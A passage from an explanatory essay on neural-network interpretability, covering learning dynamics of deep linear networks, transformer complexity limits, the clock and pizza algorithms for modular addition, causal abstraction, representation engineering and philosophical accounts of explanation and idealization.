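where τ sets the time scale and is longer when training takes smaller steps. Progress is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, then slows again as the error runs out. The solution is

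a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

where a₀ is the value of a at the start. Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half the pattern, which is (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Starting from a₀ = 0.01, the network reaches the halfway point at about 0.75τ for a pattern of strength 4 and at about 2.3τ for one of strength 1. A network with a single layer has no such preference. Starting from zero, it learns a share 1 − e^(−t/τ) of every pattern, whatever the strength.

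| Time | Two layers, s = 4 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12% | 3% | 39% |
| 1τ | 88% | 7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 100% | 36% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 80% | 95% |

Without running the two-layer network, we can know that it learns in stages, with little progress between them, and that it learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

The theory also predicts a temporary mistake. Of the four living things, only the canary can fly. A network that has learned only what the four have in common gives each the average value of 0.25 for "can fly". When it separates animals from plants but can't yet tell the two animals apart, its answer for the salmon climbs towards 0.5, the average for animals. It falls to 0 only once the network can tell them apart. Training makes this error worse for a while because the same change reduces the total error across all items and properties.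 Saxe and colleagues compare the temporary mistake to the way some children come to believe that worms have bones, and they prove that a single-layer network never goes through such a phase.

A further result concerns categories that the network will never learn. Take a dataset of Nₒ items and N_f properties, mostly noise, in which a group of Kₒ items tends to share a group of K_f properties. Whether the network picks out the group depends on

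C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

where SNR measures how much more common the properties are inside the group than outside it. If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a C of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 and 30 has a C of 0.71, and the network misses it.

This is real understanding by the test of changed cases, because anyone with the formulas can predict what would happen if the data had a weaker pattern or the network lost a layer. But nobody builds products from deep linear networks, and the solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and very small starting weights. In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues trained an ordinary nonlinear network on the same task and got similar learning curves, though they warned that the match was "likely to be problem dependent".

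### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve other researchers published in April 2026, treats the deep linear network as an early piece of a larger theory. They call this theory "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how forces move things. They think the theory is hard to develop because training is complex, not because any of it is hidden, since researchers can write down all the ingredients and measure every weight at every step.

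Some of the evidence that supporters of this view cite is regularities that nobody designed. Within a family of models, the loss falls as a power of the computing used, of the amount of data, and of the size of the network. If the power is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about 11%. Engineers use these scaling laws to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger network and more data.

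Another regularity concerns the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends as the weights change. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½kw², where w is a weight's distance from its best value and k is the curvature. With a step size of η, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηk. If η is 0.1 and k is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the weight jumps from one side of its best value to the other but gets closer each time. If k is 25, the multiplier is −1.5 and the jumps grow. They grow whenever k exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

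Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when each step uses all the training data, the curvature usually climbs to roughly that boundary, 2/η, and then stays there. Later work explained that it stays there because the jumps, as they grow, push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. It is still unclear why the curvature climbs in the first place in realistic networks.

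Theorists have also learned much by imagining networks of infinite width. As a layer gets wider, its designers have to shrink the numbers coming out of it, and the amount of shrinking affects how the network learns. Dividing the final output by the square root of the width, which is 100 for a layer of 10,000 neurons, produces a "lazy" network, whose weights hardly move during training. Dividing by the full 10,000 makes the weights move much further, and the network develops new features. The mathematics of the lazy case is more complete, but it leaves out the formation of features, which is what most people want explained.

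This work lets engineers find the best step size on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. The best step size normally changes with a network's width, which makes it expensive to find for a large model, but with the right scaling it hardly changes. This partly meets Ierusalem and Senin's standard, because engineers can correctly predict the best step size for a network that nobody has trained yet.

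Simon, Kunin and colleagues concede that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponent in a scaling law from the data and the architecture. Theorists can solve networks that are linear in their inputs or in their weights, but for networks that are linear in neither, including all the useful ones, they have solved only special cases. The researchers expect a theory of large language models to be a "heavy lift", and hope in the meantime for local theories of single parts of the process. They also accept that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

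Proponents of learning mechanics use the gas analogy that Lillicrap and Kording rejected, noting that physicists arrived at the ideal gas law, which tells us about real gases, by imagining infinitely many particles. The two positions are compatible because learning mechanics uses averages to describe how fast and how well a network learns, while Lillicrap and Kording denied that any average could describe what it has learned.

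### What a fixed number of layers rules out

An architecture can also limit what a network computes, whatever its weights. Minsky and Papert studied such limits in 1969, and theorists have since proved limits for transformers. The main one arises because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential steps before producing the next word, however long the text is.

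Theorists describe this with a class of circuits called TC⁰. A circuit here is a diagram of logic gates, unlike the circuits of the previous section. In TC⁰, the number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, and each gate can take any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuit can use a majority gate, which turns on when more than half of its inputs are on. But its depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit in TC⁰ can do whatever a transformer does in a single pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the conditions as a fixed number of layers and a numerical precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

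*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) explains that a wider network or more precise numbers give a transformer more room to store intermediate results, but don't increase its fixed number of rounds of attention (the operation that moves information between words).

One example of what this rules out is deciding whether five cups in a row all end up where they started after a long list of rearrangements. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) derives a similar limit for a task that sounds even easier. The network is given two chains of arrows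 and a point on one of them, and must find where that chain ends.

Because the theorem is about lists of every length, it implies that a given network's method must eventually fail as lists get longer, but it doesn't predict failure on any particular list. If each layer could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, for example, ten layers would be enough for a list of 1,024.

It also depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Such assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other results depended. That refutation has no direct bearing on TC⁰, but it is a reason to prefer limits that need no assumption. According to *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), Chen, Peng and Wu found the first such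 limit for the type of transformer used in chatbots. They showed that a transformer with L layers can apply L functions in sequence only if its width grows as a power of the input's length (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). This limit is weaker than the conditional one because it does not apply to a wide enough network.

Small differences in the mathematical model of a transformer can change which tasks are proved impossible. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that transformers whose attention picks out only the highest-scoring positions can't tell whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, or check whether nested brackets match. The TC⁰ result doesn't rule out the odd-number task, because circuits with majority gates can count. Such a theorem applies to a real model only if the model fits its assumptions.

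The biggest exception is the common practice of having a chatbot write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each new word takes another pass through the network, with the earlier words as input. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every instruction needs to handle only one rearrangement at a time. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a transformer with T such steps can imitate any circuit of T gates.

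Training may not find the weights that would let a network solve a problem, even when such weights exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) describes a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that learn from short examples and then have to handle longer ones. In their model of learning, transformers can do this only on tasks in the complexity class TC⁰, with or without a chain of thought.

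Someone who knows these limits can correctly predict some effects of changing a model or how it is used, without looking at its weights. For example, letting a model write out its steps should help with long lists of rearrangements, but widening its layers should not. The limits don't explain how a transformer does the many tasks that lie within them, since it might do those in any number of ways.

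### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

A network can also be bad at something that its architecture allows. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by considering the task that language models had adapted to, which was predicting the next word of internet text. Models trained this way should be biased towards likely text, even where likelihood is irrelevant, so they predicted that models would do better when the task was common, the input was likely text, or the right answer was likely text.

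They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The same rule gives the one correct answer for every message, so it shouldn't matter whether that answer is an ordinary sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

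Those figures are now out of date. In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was likely text. Models have improved much since o1, and neither study shows how much of this weakness remains in models from late 2026.

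The study is still good evidence for the view Lillicrap and Kording defend. McCoy and colleagues derived a surprising weakness from the training objective alone, and it appeared in models whose weights they could not inspect. The change in o1 fits this reasoning, because its makers had added a second objective that rewards correct answers. The predictions were only about direction, though, and the objective gave no reason to expect 13% rather than 3% or 40%.

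### What the recipe leaves out

The main objection to this view is that knowing the principles shared by all networks is not enough to know what a particular network has learned. Someone could know the training code of Claude 3.5 Haiku and every theorem above, yet be unable to say whether the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step when it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They also could not have worked out from the rules of gradient descent that Deep Patient was probably tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

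Beisbart's contrast between weather simulations and weather networks also applies to ordinary software, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in his blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He writes that people can mostly only observe a neural network's inputs and outputs. Circuit research shows that this is a little too pessimistic, but the training code alone would not have revealed the circuits researchers found.

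The deep linear network makes the objection precise. When the starting weights are small, Saxe and colleagues' solution for the two layers is approximately

W₁ = R√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Rᵀ

Here U and V describe the patterns in the data, A lists how much of each pattern the network has learned, and R is a rotation that depends on the random starting weights. R cancels out when the layers are multiplied together, so it doesn't affect the network's answers, but it does determine what each neuron responds to. With one value of R, one neuron might separate animals from plants while another separates birds from fish. A 45-degree rotation would make each neuron respond to both distinctions, with a weight of 0.71 on each. The theory therefore predicts all the network's answers about canaries, but not what any single neuron responds to.

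For someone who cares only about the answers, that is no loss. In a deep linear network, the patterns in the data completely determine the answers, which suggests a reply to the objection. Lillicrap and Kording include the data in what people should understand, and a network's particular knowledge comes from the data. Some evidence suggests that the data matters more than the design. Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators with quite different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Different networks also seem to develop more similar internal representations as they grow, which is relevant to the universality claim in "Zoom In", although recent work shows that the degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

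This reply gives up the compactness that was the view's original advantage. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review sympathetic to the approach, calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact". The training code fits on a few pages, but looking through the text or photographs used with it would take many lifetimes. A short theory of what such data contains would solve the problem, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues list this among the open questions of their field. They also expect to need the people who study features and circuits, and they compare that work to biology and their own to physics.

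Someone who has the code and all the data can train the network again and get much the same behaviour. But she will still have to look inside either network to find out how it reaches its answers.

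## The view that a network is understood through the algorithm it runs

Some researchers look inside a network to find out what it computes and by what procedure, without trying to label its neurons one at a time. The procedure, like the rules of long division, doesn't depend on which units carry out the steps or whether each unit means anything on its own. A description of it would be shorter than an inventory of parts and, unlike the training code, would describe what this particular network has learned.

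### Marr's three levels

The usual framework for this view comes from David Marr, who objected that Barlow's neuron doctrine leaves out what problem the cells are solving. *Multilevel Interpretability* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to artificial networks and illustrates it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it represents the prices in some notation and follows steps suited to that notation, such as adding the last decimal digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or silicon chips carry out those steps. Each level can be realized in more than one way at the next, since a register could add in binary instead, and either gears or chips could do the adding.

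He and his colleagues say that most research on the insides of networks is at the implementation level. McCoy's predictions about likely text instead began at the computational level, with the task the models had adapted to. They argue that a full understanding would need all three levels, and that findings at one level narrow the search at the others. Their example is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

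Marr's levels do not specify how detailed a description of an algorithm has to be. "It adds the digits and carries" and a complete list of every carry both describe the same register at the algorithmic level.

### Patterns across many neurons

Stating an algorithm requires knowing which quantities it works with, and these may not correspond to single neurons. Neuroscientists who hold the population view, also called the Hopfieldian view after the physicist John Hopfield, therefore describe many neurons together. For example, they treat the activations of a hundred neurons as one point in a hundred-dimensional space. The points for different inputs form a shape, and a computation turns one shape into another.

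The deep linear network from the previous section shows why this is attractive. The random rotation determines what each neuron responds to but doesn't change the distances between points, so the canary stays as close to the salmon and as far from the oak as before. One population description therefore covers every rotated version of the network, whereas each version would need its own neuron-by-neuron description.

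A feature defined as a direction is already a pattern across neurons. The population view also allows for shapes such as circles, where a person learns little from a single direction until she sees the whole shape.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known algorithm recovered from a trained network uses such a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Clocks work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

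The network first turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. Its attention and MLP layers then combine these values according to two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

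Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the correct remainder.

The method is easy to follow by hand for 3 + 5 modulo 7. With k = 1, each step round the circle is 360/7, or 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The two rules give

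cos(w(3+5)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin(w(3+5)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

This is the point at 51.4 degrees, which is the position of the number 1. The scores confirm it:

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
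| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but the wrong answers 0 and 2 score almost as high. With a second frequency, different wrong answers come close, so adding the two sets of scores widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The trained network used five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. They also replaced the activation of each of 433 of the 512 neurons with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%.

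Knowing the algorithm also helped Nanda and colleagues understand the training. The network soon got its training examples right but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and could see the circular method forming thousands of passes before the jump, but they could not predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained how training produces the algorithm, and traces the frequencies a network ends up using to its random starting weights.

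### Rival accounts of the same task

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm. Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different algorithm in a very similar network. They named the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza. The network that used the pizza added numbers modulo 59 and had the same design as the first, except that its attention could not vary with the input.

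The pizza method also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example with 7, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies on a line through the centre of the circle. The midpoints for the other pairs whose answer is 1 (0 and 1, 2 and 6, 4 and 4) lie on the same line. The network therefore has to work out only which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. The score for each answer becomes

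|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. A clock with one frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair. A pizza gives it 1 for 4 + 4, 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and only 0.22 for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other. Using several circles makes up for this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, it got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%.

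The extra factor shows up in the outputs. For a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that each formula accounts for 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated by the other, so the clock formula could reach 75% even if the network did not use it.

Some of Zhong and colleagues' networks may have mixed the two methods. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the researchers left the others' methods for future study.

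Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza have more in common than this suggests. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from several remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that range leaves both remainders. The frequencies narrow the candidates in a similar way. In the table above, k = 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and k = 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 gets a positive score from both. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fit this prediction well.

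In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then applied the population view by plotting the pattern across all the neurons that share a frequency, for each of the 3,481 possible sums modulo 59. The pizza network's points formed a flat disc, as expected if it adds the two positions on the circle. Zhong and colleagues' published clock network formed almost the same disc. In both cases, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. A network that received the two numbers through separate inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and the disc is a flattened version of it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice.

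That conclusion is about the first step inside the network. Zhong and colleagues had measured how independent the correct answer's score is of the gap between the two numbers, and got 0.85 for the clock network and 0.17 for the pizza. Every network in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored at least 0.97, which would make them all clocks by this measure. So networks might share a first step and still differ later. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that clocks and pizzas fill in differently. Someone who knows only the template can explain why several frequencies are needed, but can't predict whether the correct answer will get a lower score for 2 + 6 than for 4 + 4.

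Whether an algorithm is visible can also depend on the terms used to describe the network. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that they had no neat method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. The sum is 7, which counts as 1 because the powers repeat every six steps, so the answer is 3¹, or 3. The ordinary product, 24, also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Reordering the numbers by exponent reveals that the network uses only a few frequencies.

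A longer dispute concerns networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, like two steps of the cup problem in the previous section. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that these networks represent each rearrangement as a table of numbers and multiply the tables. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and found almost no sign of such multiplication. In their account, a typical neuron responds when a particular object is certainly not in a particular place. With five objects and five places, there are 25 such tests, which are enough to identify any rearrangement.

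The neuron does this by checking whether two numbers, one from each input, cancel out. If this account is right, flipping the signs of both numbers should do no harm, while flipping only one should ruin accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs flipped and 0% with only one flipped. Stander and colleagues also found that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both sides had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller account and, as a strict test, checked whether a computer could use it to prove a network's accuracy faster than by trying every input. The resulting proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time. Proofs based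 on the older accounts gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the method Stander and colleagues had proposed. The results pointed the same way as before, so the original results were weak evidence for that method. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only "roughly half the models we examine".

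Even for these tiny networks, which do exact mathematics, researchers announced a complete explanation more than once before someone found more to explain. But much of the earlier work survived. Nobody in the dispute over addition denies that the networks studied use sine waves at a limited set of frequencies. In this field, "fully understood" is best taken to mean that researchers have a good account of particular networks at one level of detail.

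### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction generalizes the idea behind many of these tests. An algorithm describes a network if swapping the network's internal states has the effects the algorithm predicts.

A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both orders give the same answer, so outputs alone can't reveal which order the network uses. To find out, researchers can run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and, partway through, replace the activations that they think hold the subtotal with those from a run on 4 + 5 + 7. The network should then answer 12 (9 + 3) if the subtotal is of the first two numbers, or 13 (1 + 12) if it is of the last two.

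Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The swap of Texas features for California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines an algorithm as an abstraction of a network if every such swap in the algorithm gives the same output as the matching swap in the network. Networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) scores them by the share of swaps that give the same output.

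The method suits the population view because the quantity doesn't have to be stored in particular neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to quantities spread across many units. Researchers can look for a rotation of the activations that concentrates such a quantity along a few new axes, and then swap only the values along those axes.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory leaves open which swaps to test. How much a high score shows depends on that choice. If the second sum had been 4 + 5 + 6, both methods would have predicted 12, and the experiment could not have shown which one the network used.

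### Studying representations from the top down

Nanda's group started with weights and neurons and worked up to an algorithm. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that this is the wrong direction for large models. They think researchers should start with large-scale patterns, as scientists who study other complex systems usually do. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

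Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a large model has a short explanation, and they add that shortening an explanation would leave out the unusual cases where the risks often lie. They also think bottom-up work has a poor record. Google DeepMind, for example, lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

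Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. One simple way to find such a pattern is to record activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, and compare the averages. If two neurons average 3 and 1 for honest answers and 1 and 2 for dishonest ones, the difference is (2, −1), and adding some of this to the activations should make the model more honest. Real models use thousands of dimensions. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and harder to attack. They also say that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests to them that overall organisation matters more than any single component.

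Their essay in AI Frontiers partly responds to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for more work on mechanisms and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He said such work could, among other benefits, help people understand the patterns that AI finds in DNA and protein sequences. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the MRI comparison supports their side, because a real MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron.

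The weather analogy is weaker than it looks. Forecasters can ignore molecules because they have laws for pressure, temperature and wind, and nobody has found comparable laws for the inside of a language model. A direction for honesty also leaves most of the algorithm unexplained. He and colleagues ask how a model represents the truth, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce a lie. Finding a direction that makes lies less common might answer part of this, but it wouldn't explain how the model produces a lie.

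He and colleagues see no need to choose between the two directions, because work from each limits what the other can plausibly find. Research on modular addition supports this. Close study of weights and neurons revealed the frequencies, and study of whole groups of neurons then revealed a similarity between networks that others had classed as different. Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of the returns as "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh if the aim is to understand a mechanism, but fairer as a complaint about practical uses.

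### Whether an algorithm holds beyond the inputs examined

A tidy algorithm might fit only the inputs that its discoverers happened to study. For modular addition, this objection has little force, because there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113 and researchers can try them all. (Trying them all still doesn't show which algorithm produced the answers, since clocks and pizzas can both be perfectly accurate.)

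Nobody can test a language model on every input, and some explanations have failed on new ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which the sentences that most activated one neuron shared a clear pattern. On a different set of texts, the pattern vanished. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those components did less well, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. Top-down methods face the same risk, because a direction found with one set of honest and dishonest answers may not work for other kinds of lie.

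*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes more encouraging evidence from Feucht and colleagues, who studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They found that the model uses a single mechanism for adding in base 10 across months, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate method for each. A general method gives people a reason to expect correct answers to sums that nobody has tested, which a list of past successes does not. The expectation holds only as long as the model keeps using that mechanism and the mechanism keeps controlling the answer. Anyone relying on it would also need to know what makes the model use the mechanism, and whether an oddly worded question might lead it to do something else.

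Some of a network's abilities may not follow any simple algorithm. Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved that problem long ago. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, quoted in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, wants to know how each stage of a network transforms its representations, but advises his colleagues to prepare for "mechanisms that elude a concise mathematical description". Addition was an easier case because mathematicians had already worked out the trigonometry, so the researchers could recognise it in the network.

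## The view that understanding depends on the purpose

The circular method for adding numbers is easy to follow for anyone who remembers school trigonometry, but means little to other people. It explains how a network gets its sums right, but not why training settled on those five frequencies. Some philosophers hold that all understanding depends on the person and the question in this way. On their view, it only makes sense to ask whether someone understands a network well enough for a particular task, and the answer can differ from one person to the next.

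### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question is always about why one thing happened rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because features for Texas were active and those for California were not. It answered "Austin" rather than "Houston" because features for naming a capital were active. Both explanations are correct, but neither would satisfy someone who had asked the other question. Context also determines what kind of explanation is relevant. Someone who asks how the model learned any capitals at all probably wants to hear about its training text.

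Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that if nothing limits what counts as relevant, anything can explain anything, and an astrologer can explain a death by the positions of the planets. For networks, experiments provide much of the needed limit. People's interests determine which question they ask, but not whether an answer is correct. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento" regardless of what anyone was interested in.

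Whether an answer meets de Regt's criterion depends on who receives it. He and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as molecules hitting the walls of a container can see that heating it will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit harder. Similarly, someone used to reading equations can see from Saxe and colleagues' formula that a deep linear network learns strong patterns first, but a reader without that skill can't.

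This is close to the test of changed cases from section 1, but the test must also name who is taking it. Páez makes a related proposal for AI in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, as do Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. Speith and colleagues define understanding by what a person can do.

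One worry about this view is that people can succeed at a task without understanding anything. For example, an engineer might correct a chatbot's unwanted behavior by trying settings at random until one worked. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) rules out luck by requiring skills that the person is responsible for having.

### Explanations that are useful and strictly false

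If understanding depends on purpose, a false description might provide understanding. The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik think this happens throughout science. Scientists deliberately describe things inaccurately, a practice called idealization, because an accurate description would be too complicated to use or would hide the pattern they care about.

The standard example for this view is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which leaves out the space molecules take up and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure only about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation, which accounts for both. In a one-litre container the gap is about 11%. The law is false in both cases, but in the larger container the falsehood does no harm, and the user can learn from it that attraction between molecules hardly matters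 there.

Some idealizations are much more extreme. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain how this evolved with a model in which two bats repeatedly choose whether to share. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Potochnik argues that these assumptions are necessary because without them the pattern would be lost among everything else that affects real bats.

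Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this to LIME, a method that explains single decisions. Suppose a bank's network has refused someone a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one and a smaller debt in another, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple formula to the network's outputs, multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The largest weights indicate which inputs mattered most.

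The formula is false as a description of the network, which does something far more complicated, but it can still be accurate near the input being explained. If a network computed x², LIME would find something close to the line 6x − 9 around x = 3. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the network 9.61, but at 6 the line gives 27 and the network 36.

Critics such as Boris Babic and his colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold", because they come from a second model that works differently from the first and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that the gas law differs from a real gas in the same ways. He cites a network that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the network relied on snow in the background, which was enough to know that it would fail on other photographs.

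The husky case supports him, but the comparison with gases is only partly fair, because physicists know where the gas law breaks down. LIME users do get a warning when the method can't find a decent fit, but a loan applicant given a list of weights has little idea how different an application would have to be before the list stopped applying. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) notes further complaints that explanation methods disagree with one another and that people can manipulate them. She agrees that science has never demanded strict truth, so the remaining task is to tell useful idealizations from deceptive ones.

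Fleisher defines a system as interpretable only for a given stakeholder, meaning someone who builds, uses or is affected by it. Tying interpretability to a stakeholder doesn't always lower the standard. An engineer looking for faults can work with a rough hint. But if a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low when the network rejected her for another reason, the bank has failed her, even if she follows the explanation easily.

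### Two teams change their aims

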